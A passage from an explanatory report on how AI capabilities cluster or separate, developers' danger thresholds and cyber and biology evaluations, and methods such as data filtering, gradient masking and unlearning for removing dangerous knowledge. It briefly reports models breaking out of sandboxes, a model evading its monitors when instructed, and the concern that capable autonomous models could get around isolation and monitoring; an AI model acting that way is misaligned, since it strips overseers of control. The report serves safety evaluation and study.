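The values of $v$ are invented, and the tests are the same in every row. Haznitrama and colleagues tested a handful of recent models on a set of picture puzzles and found almost no correlation (0.09) between the models' puzzle scores and their averages on standard benchmarks. The puzzles might measure something separate from general ability, or the models' range of general ability might have been too narrow for a correlation to show.

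### What the common factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models' benchmark scores differ beyond general ability. In the data behind the index, the first principal component explained about half the variance and weighted every major benchmark positively. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks, operating a computer and building factories in a video game, but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics.

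A colleague of the author recognised the list of benchmarks as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that Anthropic's priorities shaped its models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and this hadn't also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

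That is some evidence that developers can make a model better at some abilities relative to others, and it concerns agentic work, which is closer than school exams to the abilities large-scale harm might require. The effect was small, however. Claude models were weaker at mathematics than their other scores suggested, but far from unable to do it. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, so both components depend partly on guesses.

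### Size as a common cause

Kearns thinks researchers in studies like these may have mistaken size for ability. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Human brains have no equivalent that predicts test scores nearly as well. If a factor analysis doesn't account for model size, the largest factor may just be a rough measure of it. Earlier results are consistent with this. The comprehension factor in the study by Burnell and colleagues correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size, and the general factor in Ilić and Gignac correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters.

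Kearns tested whether abilities rise together across 4,395 openly available models, using 19 kinds of multiple-choice question, including questions about sarcasm, logical deduction and the positions of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. To remove the effect of model size, he predicted each score from size alone and subtracted the prediction from the real score. The average correlation then fell to 0.48. Size explained 12% of the variation in scores on one task and 52% on another.

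Size explains part of the pattern, but a model that beats others of its size on one task still tends to beat them on the rest. This could reflect a general intelligence, but it could also come from other differences that affect many scores at once. Two models with seven billion parameters might have trained on very different amounts of text, or one developer might have chosen its text more carefully. Contamination, where test questions appear in the training text, would also raise a model's scores on all the tasks.

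To separate size from ability, Kearns builds it into the factor model. In his structured capabilities model, each model has several capabilities, which depend partly on its size:

$$f_{ik} = w_k \log n_i + \varepsilon_{ik}, \qquad x_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

Here $n_i$ is the model's parameter count, and $w_k$ measures how quickly capability $k$ grows with size. The term $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far the model's capability $k$ is above or below the level predicted from its size. The scores $x_{ij}$ depend on the capabilities through loadings, as before. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right and no model can score above 100%.

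With these changes, the analysis yields three substantial factors instead of one dominant one. One covers simple counting and parsing, and it improves first as models get larger. Another covers step-by-step reasoning and sensitivity to meaning, as in detecting sarcasm. The third covers tasks that require keeping track of something over many steps, and it appears mostly in the largest models.

Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size. His own comparison of models gives reason to doubt this.

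| Relationship between ability and score | Size included? | Share of common variance, largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor had already split before Kearns added model size, so the S-shaped curve seems to account for most of the change. A straight line fits badly when scores on easy tasks level off near the maximum while scores on hard ones are only starting to improve, and this may cause a factor analysis to group tasks in misleading ways.

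Including size did improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity on two standard measures. When Kearns used both the model and the method of Ruan and colleagues to predict scores on a task he had held back, the model had smaller average errors. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. All the questions came from one benchmark, so the three factors might not appear in a broader set of tests.

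The three capabilities also all grow with model size, so a developer who trains a larger model in the usual way should still expect all three to improve, whether or not a general ability underlies them. Kearns's objection matters more for understanding what is inside a model than for forecasting how the next one will score.

### Why correlation doesn't settle separability

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data, with scores rising together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Only in the contingent world could a developer leave out one ability by not working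 on it.

The six models below are invented. Models A to E trained in the usual way, on text about all subjects, and F trained like E but without any text about chemistry.

| Model | Coding score | Chemistry score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 |
| B | 35 | 33 |
| C | 50 | 48 |
| D | 65 | 66 |
| E | 80 | 78 |
| F (no chemistry in training) | 80 | 12 |

Across models A to E, the correlation between coding and chemistry scores is above 0.99. Someone who had seen only these five would predict a chemistry score of about 80 for any model that scored 80 in coding. That prediction is nearly right for E but wrong by 68 points for F. The first five models had all studied both subjects, so their scores were no guide to how a model such as F, which had studied only one, would perform.

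F might also have scored 70 in chemistry. Perhaps learning to code teaches a model to reason so well that it can work out most of the chemistry from a few facts it picked up elsewhere. The scores of A to E would be the same either way, so somebody has to train F to find out. Some developers have now run this kind of experiment with real models and subjects. Testing more ordinary models, even thousands of them, wouldn't help. One F among thousands would also barely change the correlation, so a general factor can be very strong and still have exceptions.

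The pupils in the school are like A to E. Their scores in French and chemistry rise together because they attend lessons in both, but a pupil who skipped every chemistry lesson could still speak French. Burnell and colleagues note that a person can have one ability without another, even though human abilities correlate. These abilities may correlate partly because complex tasks draw on several of them at once.

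A weak correlation doesn't prove that abilities are separable either. If every leading model reads equally well, differences in reading can't explain differences in legal skill, and the correlation between the two will be about zero. Yet a model that lost its ability to read would fail every written question about law. Correlations across models reflect how the models differ, but separability is about what happens to the rest of a model when one part of it changes.

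### What to expect from the next model

The correlations are still useful for prediction. If a developer trains its next model with more data and computation but otherwise changes little, the abilities that rose together last time will probably do so again. A company that only wants better coding should therefore expect its new model to know more chemistry too, and it would be careless to skip the chemistry tests.

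The size of the improvement is harder to predict. If two tests have a correlation of 0.73, the average Ilić and Gignac found, and the relationship is linear with normally distributed errors, a model two standard deviations above average on one test should be about $0.73 \times 2 = 1.46$ standard deviations above average on the other, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 2.8. Its second score will almost certainly be above average, but it could be barely above or extraordinary. Averaging several tests gives a better estimate of general ability and so narrows the range, though it can't remove the variation specific to the test being predicted.

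Among close rivals, a model's ability in one field is a much less reliable guide to its ability in another. If the correlation among this year's best models is only 0.2, a model two standard deviations above their average in coding is expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in chemistry, with a range from about −1.5 to 2.3. Knowing which company had the best coding model would tell a regulator very little about which company's model was most dangerous in chemistry.

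Abilities can also rise together while remaining at very different levels, as software and computer use did in METR's estimates of time horizons. Standardised scores don't show such a gap because they measure how a model compares with other models, not whether it can do the job. Most tests in these studies cover academic questions, coding or short exercises, so forecasts based on them are less reliable for abilities such as winning allies.

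These forecasts all apply to ordinary models. In the contingent world, Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving across the board only while developers have the money and the will to work on all of them. If a developer deliberately stops working on chemistry, or filters it out of the training data, the model is no longer ordinary, and the correlation among A to E doesn't reliably predict its abilities.

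## Danger thresholds set for separate domains

Among closely matched models, skill at coding may be a poor guide to skill at chemistry, so a developer worried about chemical weapons has to test for the relevant abilities directly. Several large developers now do this under written policies, which set capability thresholds in a few dangerous domains. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is committed to adding safeguards. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model knows enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, then the company has to guard it more closely against misuse and theft.

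### Where developers draw the lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three domains. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while one at the Critical threshold could open a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a lower cutoff than Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

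| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
| Cyber | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or runs a new kind of attack given only a goal |
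| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as an excellent mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or speeds it up fivefold for several months |

The safeguards also differ by domain. A model rated High in any domain needs strong security. If the rating is in biology or cyber, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse before releasing the model. Only a High cyber rating automatically requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale use inside the company.

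Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes its table of thresholds among recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. For AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Its summary of the policy tests doesn't include cyber, the domain in which OpenAI has declared its highest level. The system card reports cyber results separately.

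The threshold definitions keep changing. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates in August to that threshold and the one for new weapons. Two findings of "not crossed" made a few months apart may therefore be based on different definitions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company mitigates it. Google DeepMind (2025) later added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, starting in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company begins assessing and reducing a risk at the tracked level, when the risk is significant but not yet critical. This helps because a model just below the critical level might otherwise get no extra protection.

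Developers and institutes also disagree about which domains to include. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses seven: cyber offence, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion. Each has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework the same year and handles it through its usage rules.

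### GPT-6 Astra at three levels

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cyber in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The cyber rating then rose above the biology rating. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical in cyber, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating on 1 September. Astra remained High in biology, and it scored below the level that would indicate High on a test of AI research.

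OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a cyber assessment in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without offering any ideas of their own. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

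Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends on what counts as "many" critical systems and how well defended they have to be. OpenAI judges such cases on all the evidence. It was probably right to choose the higher rating, because underrating Astra could do much more harm than overrating it.

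OpenAI used four written tests for the High threshold in biology. It set the marks in advance based on human experts' performance, usually at the score that would put someone in the top fifth.

| Test | Mark for High | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
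| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the tests, and a third only if refusals count as correct. On the third, the scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. If Astra could have answered the refused questions as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86% and still passed. Counting refusals as correct is therefore reasonable here, because otherwise OpenAI would have mistaken them for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI also thinks this test and the one on unpublished procedures may have become too easy.

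Astra did not exceed OpenAI's threshold on any of the four tests for the Critical level. On one, which measures how well a model predicts how small changes will affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. These thresholds are less firm than they look, since OpenAI chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them.

The AI research test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra's 78% score amounts to 32 of them. So Astra could break into a leading browser without help but did not meet the threshold for a good research assistant.

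Reaching a threshold also has to trigger some action. The 2025 framework told OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the company hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was revising the rules when it already had a model that might be Critical, and that its new monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, then judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The threshold slowed the company down, but OpenAI decided much of what the threshold required after its model had come close to reaching it.

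METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the policies it compared for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Astra's case suggests that such a condition is more useful if the developer has already written down what would let work resume.

### Anthropic's models and the doubling line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had already found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2, and Opus 5.5 didn't improve on several of them. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI and said the model was far from being able to replace its scientists and engineers.

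Mythos 5.2 followed in November and was better at cyber work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that this model hadn't reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes one of the biology exercises behind this decision. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for teams using Opus 5.5, yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

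He agrees with the decision but reasonably asks what result would have changed it. A threshold without a number leaves room for good judgement, but it also lets a developer conclude, after each modest improvement, that the model still hasn't quite crossed it.

Thezvi rejects Anthropic's finding on AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. At 1.9, a year's progress takes 6.3 months, compared with six months at the doubling threshold. The estimate was for a newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Because the range reaches 3, nobody could be confident that Anthropic was still below the threshold, though the estimate isn't enough to show that Mythos 5.2 crossed it.

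### An attack in 32 steps

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt a complete attack on computers built for the purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from initial exploration to full control. The Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

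Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. A model with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. The jump from three to six may also reflect only a small improvement at each step, because the chances multiply from step to step, as in the ten-stage takeover plan. If a model had the same chance at all 32 steps and couldn't retry, raising that chance from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise its completion rate from 30% to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a gradual improvement in skill can still change the completion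 rate suddenly.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test measures whether a model can take over a weakly defended network by itself. Staying hidden seems to be harder. OpenAI reports that in another set of Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection.

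### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI helps people make biological weapons by giving novices safer laboratory work that requires similar skills, since letting them make a weapon would be irresponsible. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues did this with 153 people and a series of tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic code. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time.

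Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a useful effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial this small would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The group with AI did better at some individual tasks. About 69% of its members grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

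These results are still much less alarming than those from the written tests. A written question presents a problem that somebody has already noticed and described, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench has to realise that something is wrong, work out which details matter, judge whether the model's advice makes sense and then carry it out by hand. On the virology test in the Astra system card, for example, the 36 virologists who took it averaged 22%, less than half of Astra's score, but presumably they can all handle a virus in a laboratory, which Astra cannot physically do.

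The trial doesn't show whether Astra belongs above the High threshold, because its participants used models more than a year older. OpenAI also defines High by comparison with the tools of 2021, while Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet of 2025. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies might change its rating and treats Astra as High in the meantime. This is sensible, but it means the biology rating is a precaution based on written answers, whereas testers have watched Astra do much of what the cyber rating describes.

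### Harm that needs several moderate abilities

Separate thresholds can miss a system that is fairly good in every domain. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 4 out of 5 in each of biology, cyber and persuasion, and some attack needs only 3 in each. A system at (3, 3, 3) could carry out the attack without crossing any threshold. A system at (5, 0, 0) would cross the biology threshold but be useless for this attack.

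Small improvements can also compound along a single route, as they do in the 32-step attack. Raising a novice's chance of success from 50% to 65% at each of five independent stages makes the whole plan almost four times as likely to work, but testing each stage separately would show only a modest benefit.

OpenAI's rules for choosing domains make this problem harder to avoid. A capability gets its own thresholds only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI left out persuasion because it didn't fit these criteria. Persuasion may not fit them on its own, but persuading an employee to hand over a password could be the one step that a mediocre hacker can't manage. The framework also has a research category for models that can survive, copy themselves and acquire resources, with no High or Critical threshold so far.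 This category covers only severe harm that doesn't depend on capabilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. Both categories could miss a model that needs some hacking ability to spread, but not enough to count as High in cyber.

Developers have answers to this criticism. OpenAI assesses cyber risk across whole operations, and its scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a break-in at international financial institutions. It also looks for people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across several accounts or products. In biology, it considers the full path to a weapon and where different kinds of attacker would get stuck. The Institute's network also tests whether a model can combine skills, because a model that fails any one of the 32 steps cannot finish.

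The framework also allows for at least one combination across domains. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, is a research category. OpenAI says it will need a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model with this ability is High or Critical in any tracked domain. The definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, so it covers some of what was in the persuasion category OpenAI removed.

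These answers work better for the steps of one attack than for harm that draws on several domains. One practical difficulty is the number of combinations. OpenAI's framework has three tracked categories and five research categories, which make 28 possible pairs and 56 groups of three, and nobody could design good tests for all of them. Evaluators could test a few realistic scenarios instead, but that only protects against combinations that somebody thought of.

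### Abilities that nobody aimed for

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that it hadn't specifically trained the model to find and exploit software flaws. It attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If this is right, a developer can't stay below a cyber threshold just by declining to work on hacking, because the coding improvements its customers want will also take its models past the threshold.

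This objection is more fundamental than the one about combinations, because it suggests that performance in different domains depends partly on one general ability. The comparison of Astra with Sol gives it some support. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, asked both models to reproduce biological AI programs from published papers. Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol 69%. Most of that work is programming, so a model that programs better would also score higher on this biology test.

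Other biology scores showed little or no improvement. Astra and Sol were almost identical at predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly (0.528 and 0.529), and Astra scored lower than Sol on another of SecureBio's tests (61.6% against 67.6%). The general gains seem to have extended to the parts of biology that resemble coding, but mostly not to the others. This is a reason to keep separate tests and to repeat all of them after an improvement that looks unrelated.

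Some safeguards don't depend on assigning a danger to the right domain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several, including isolating models during research, testing their alignment before internal use and monitoring them after release. Monitoring can stop a misbehaving agent even if no threshold covers what it is doing. But these safeguards can fail because of the abilities that the thresholds measure. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get around its isolation and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

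## Adding, removing and restricting a single capability

Anthropic attributes much of Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements, including better coding. Researchers call it transfer when training in one domain improves performance in another. Stronger transfer makes it harder for a developer to raise one ability by itself. Researchers can measure transfer by training copies of one model on different subjects and comparing how their abilities change, but they can't measure it from correlations between finished models.

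### How far training in one subject spreads

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward whenever the final answer was right (reinforcement learning). Each row below gives average percentage scores across four tests.

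| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 instead of 51.0, but that doesn't match the four scores they list.)

Both copies got better at other kinds of reasoning, but only the rewarded copy kept its everyday abilities. The imitating copy's score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern across more than 20 published models, and they think rewards do less damage because they change the model less. On mathematics problems, the rewarded copy's internal representations differed from the original model's less than half as much as the imitating copy's did.

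The gain in other reasoning depends heavily on one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% with rewards and to 68.6% with imitation. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6% to 46.2% with rewards and only to 37.5% with imitation. Part of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, since a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions can fail by not doing so. The distinction is important because it would matter a great deal for the argument about risk if mathematics practice made a model six times as good at planning.

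Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to rule out that explanation by training each copy until its scores stopped improving. They trained copies of two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, rewarding each copy for right answers in one of six domains, with 3,000 examples per domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from a different domain. Scores on simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it), logic puzzles and questions about tables improved much only with training in the same domain.

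Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' pretraining data, which included a lot of mathematics, code and science. Almost any practice at reasoning therefore helped to bring out those abilities, whereas the models had to learn the less familiar tasks. Selecting training examples by difficulty improved results within a domain but reduced the benefit to others, so developers have some control over how far an improvement spreads.

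More recent studies also found that transfer is uneven, but their results differ on which subjects gain. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on 1,000 questions from one domain at a time and found that the effect on other domains varied sharply with the training domain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared four domains using mathematically provable minimum accuracies. Nine of the twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain improved on the original model. Training on mathematics raised the minimum for general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points. Mathematics was the hardest of the four to improve by training on other domains, although it was among the easiest in Cheng and colleagues'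 study.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with another model rating the answers, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics problems did. This is the most awkward result for anyone who hopes to divide capability at this stage, because a developer who kept mathematics out of the training would still get a model that was better at mathematics.

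This makes sense if the training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. All these experiments began with models that had been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anyone who wants a model without a particular ability probably has to intervene during pretraining.

The studies also leave out much that matters for large-scale harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that earlier work on transfer trained models without tools, and *Where and What to Reward?* didn't cover long tasks. None of these studies measured whether training a model to code also makes it better at breaking into computers, so the evidence for that link is mostly Anthropic's own account of its models.

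### Leaving a subject out of the training text

A model that is never trained on text about a subject may never learn that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. A simple program flagged documents containing two or more suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and a small AI classifier then decided which of them to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same amount of filtered or unfiltered text.

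O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that use fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would give a score of 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model had to judge each answer separately, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on it. These models' abilities outside biology didn't noticeably suffer. Filtering the training data used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

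The filtered models were also hard to retrain. They stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text, while safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would require more expertise. This would hinder an amateur much more than a government. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that better-tuned retraining can substantially reduce the durability reported in earlier studies, so such figures are best read as upper limits on durability.

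Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), filtering lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in the harmless abilities tested. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. That description is fair, but the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that it had little of the knowledge WMDP tests.

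Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that does well in a trial can do badly on real documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful documents in the trial, but versions of the same model had written those documents. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on real documents, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one with no filtering, although the filtering was meant to lower the score. They suggest that this happened because real documents differ from the artificial ones and because harmfulness is hard to specify in a short instruction.

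Removing whole documents also wastes text. An article about growing vegetables indoors may mention *E. coli* in one sentence, and a strict filter could discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

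The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated the explanation that a red eye can come from "a combination of factors, including a combination of factors such as a red eye". Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

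Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. A small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns the specifics of each subject. This is encouraging because the models people worry about are very large. But the trend comes from models that are tiny by current standards, and none of them could reason well enough to infer much that it hadn't read.

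### Confining a subject to parts that can be deleted

If the labels used to filter training data miss some of the virology text, the model will learn from that text. Developers can instead let the model learn virology but try to keep the knowledge in parameters they can delete afterwards.

During training, a program calculates how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. These calculated changes are called gradients, and blocking some of them controls where learning takes place. *Gradient Routing* (2024) used this method to confine virology to a small part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was 0.182 higher on text related to biological weapons and 0.032 higher on general web text. (For comparison, an increase of 0.182 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability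 on average.)

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology:

1. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, only a reserved set of parameters changes.
2. When it reads an article labelled as something else, the reserved parameters are off, so the others learn to work without them.
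3. When the label is uncertain, every parameter can change.
4. At the end of training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The third step lets less biology knowledge into the other parameters than one might expect, because once the reserved parameters know some biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those parameters too. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that this made the method less sensitive to missing labels than filtering. With this method, the Wikipedia model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

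*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that added four small, removable modules to a model with 800 million parameters, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be turned on or off, so one training run produces $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. Text from a restricted subject always trains that subject's module. In this experiment it also trained the shared parameters half the time, which helps the model learn the subject but makes the separation less strict.

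To measure what a model has lost, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{C_{\text{match}}}{C_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{full}}$ is the computation used to train an ordinary model, and $C_{\text{match}}$ is the amount that model had used when it was as good at the subject as the altered model. The ratio would be 0 if the removal were perfect and 1 if the altered model had lost no ability in the subject. In a trial with children's stories, removing the stories about deadlines gave 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with the modules. The ratio stays well above zero partly because stories about deadlines use much the same language as other stories.

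With complete labels, the modules removed the four real subjects about as well as filtering did and had little effect on everything else. This was also true in models of up to 5 billion parameters in a narrower test that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the text, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. The modules clearly did better, but a model 60% of the way through its training already knows a fair amount, so good labels still matter a great deal.

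### Trying to make a finished model forget

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the subject. Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024 along with an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains the model further so that its internal representations of dangerous text move towards a random pattern, while its representations of other text stay roughly the same. This takes much less compute than training a new model.

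At first RMU can look better than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model was far worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models were, but its error fell steeply almost as soon as they began retraining it. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text different versions of their model had to read before they matched an ordinary one:

| Method | Text needed to relearn biology |
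|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The advantage is sometimes smaller. Rathi and Radford found that reversing token removal took 13 times as much text as reversing RMU, but reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Roland and colleagues found that a small amount of retraining mostly reversed another unlearning method.

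*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training often adds a kind of wrapper around the model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place underneath, so retraining only has to remove the wrapper. If so, a bad score after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and testers should also measure how quickly it comes back.

### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

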